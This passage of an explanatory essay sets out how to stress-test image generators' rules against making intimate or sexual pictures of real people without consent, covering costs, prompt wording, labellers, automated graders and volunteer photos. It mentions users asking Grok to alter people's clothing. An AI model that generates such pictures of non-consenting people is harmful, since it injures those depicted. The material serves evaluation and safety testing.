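Checking the pictures costs more than generating them. Yang and colleagues paid Google 3.9 cents per picture and OpenAI 1.1 cents, so generating 21,600 pictures would cost about $840 or $240 at those prices. If three people each spent half a minute checking every picture, they would need 540 hours in total.

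Most products can't receive approval from the people depicted, so their tests can omit the cells that involve approval. That leaves 48 cells and 14,400 trials for one scene. Each additional scene needs its own set of trials, so adding the embrace and the street party would triple the total. A company with a small budget should start with the cells where a mistake is most harmful or most likely.

The wording should vary as well, because 300 copies of one prompt mainly test that prompt. Real requests are a good source. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that users asked Grok to change people's clothes, and some asked for an intimate, couple-like pose, which a tester thinking mainly about nudity might leave out.

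### Who decides the borderline cases

In the proposed test, labellers only need to describe what the picture shows, for instance whether two people are hugging as friends or as lovers. They don't have to guess whether a stranger agreed to the picture. The testers chose the relationship and the consent signal themselves, so the written rule determines whether the system should have made the picture.

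Labellers will still disagree about some hugs. They should come from different countries and age groups, since what seems friendly in one place can seem romantic in another. Testers should report the disputed pictures separately, with the share of labellers on each side, because dropping them all would make the test easier and less useful. If half the labellers consider a hug romantic, the rule needs clearer wording.

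Company staff can settle what their own rule means, but they shouldn't be the only judges of whether it is good. Attitude surveys can help with that judgement, as can people who have been the target of such pictures.

An automated grader makes a test of this size affordable. OpenAI's grader for Images 2.0 used the consensus of ten judgements. This reduces random mistakes, but a grader that misapplies the policy can make the same mistake ten times. *VETO* (2026), a study of a method for protecting photos from AI editing, compared an automated grader with people who didn't know which editing model or protection method they were judging. On one editor, the grader's and the people's success rates for the method differed by at most one percentage point. On another, the gap was larger, and the people accepted more edits than the grader did. A grader that agrees with people on one product may not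 agree with them on another, so people should check a sample of its decisions for each product.

### Where the photos come from

A test of rules about consent shouldn't use photos of people who haven't agreed to take part. Volunteers need to know which scenes the testers will request, who will appear with them, who will see the results and how long the company being tested may keep the uploads. Both people in each pair also have to agree to be depicted together.

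Twenty-five volunteers can form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 different pairs, exactly enough for one cell. But each face appears in 24 pairs, so the 300 trials aren't fully independent. If the system has trouble with one person's face, that alone could cause 24 failures. If one volunteer withdraws, the test loses 24 pairs. A larger group would solve both problems. Some volunteers have to be real couples who can supply photos of themselves together.

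Public figures are harder to recruit. A few local councillors might take part, but a film star is unlikely to let testers request four hundred fake images of them kissing someone. The testers could ask for permission to use a small number of well-known faces in cartoons and accept that the results in those cells will be less certain.

Generated faces avoid most of these difficulties and are the better choice for sexual scenes, where a leak could hurt even a consenting volunteer (Reuters didn't request nudity or explicit sex). However, a system may recognise generated faces as invented and apply different rules, as Seedance does. Yang and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's editors treated human-made and AI-generated pictures almost alike, with differences of less than two percentage points, but the pictures weren't mainly portraits. Testers could run the harmless scenes with both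 real and generated faces. If the results match, they have some reason to trust results from generated faces in scenes where they wouldn't want to use a real person.
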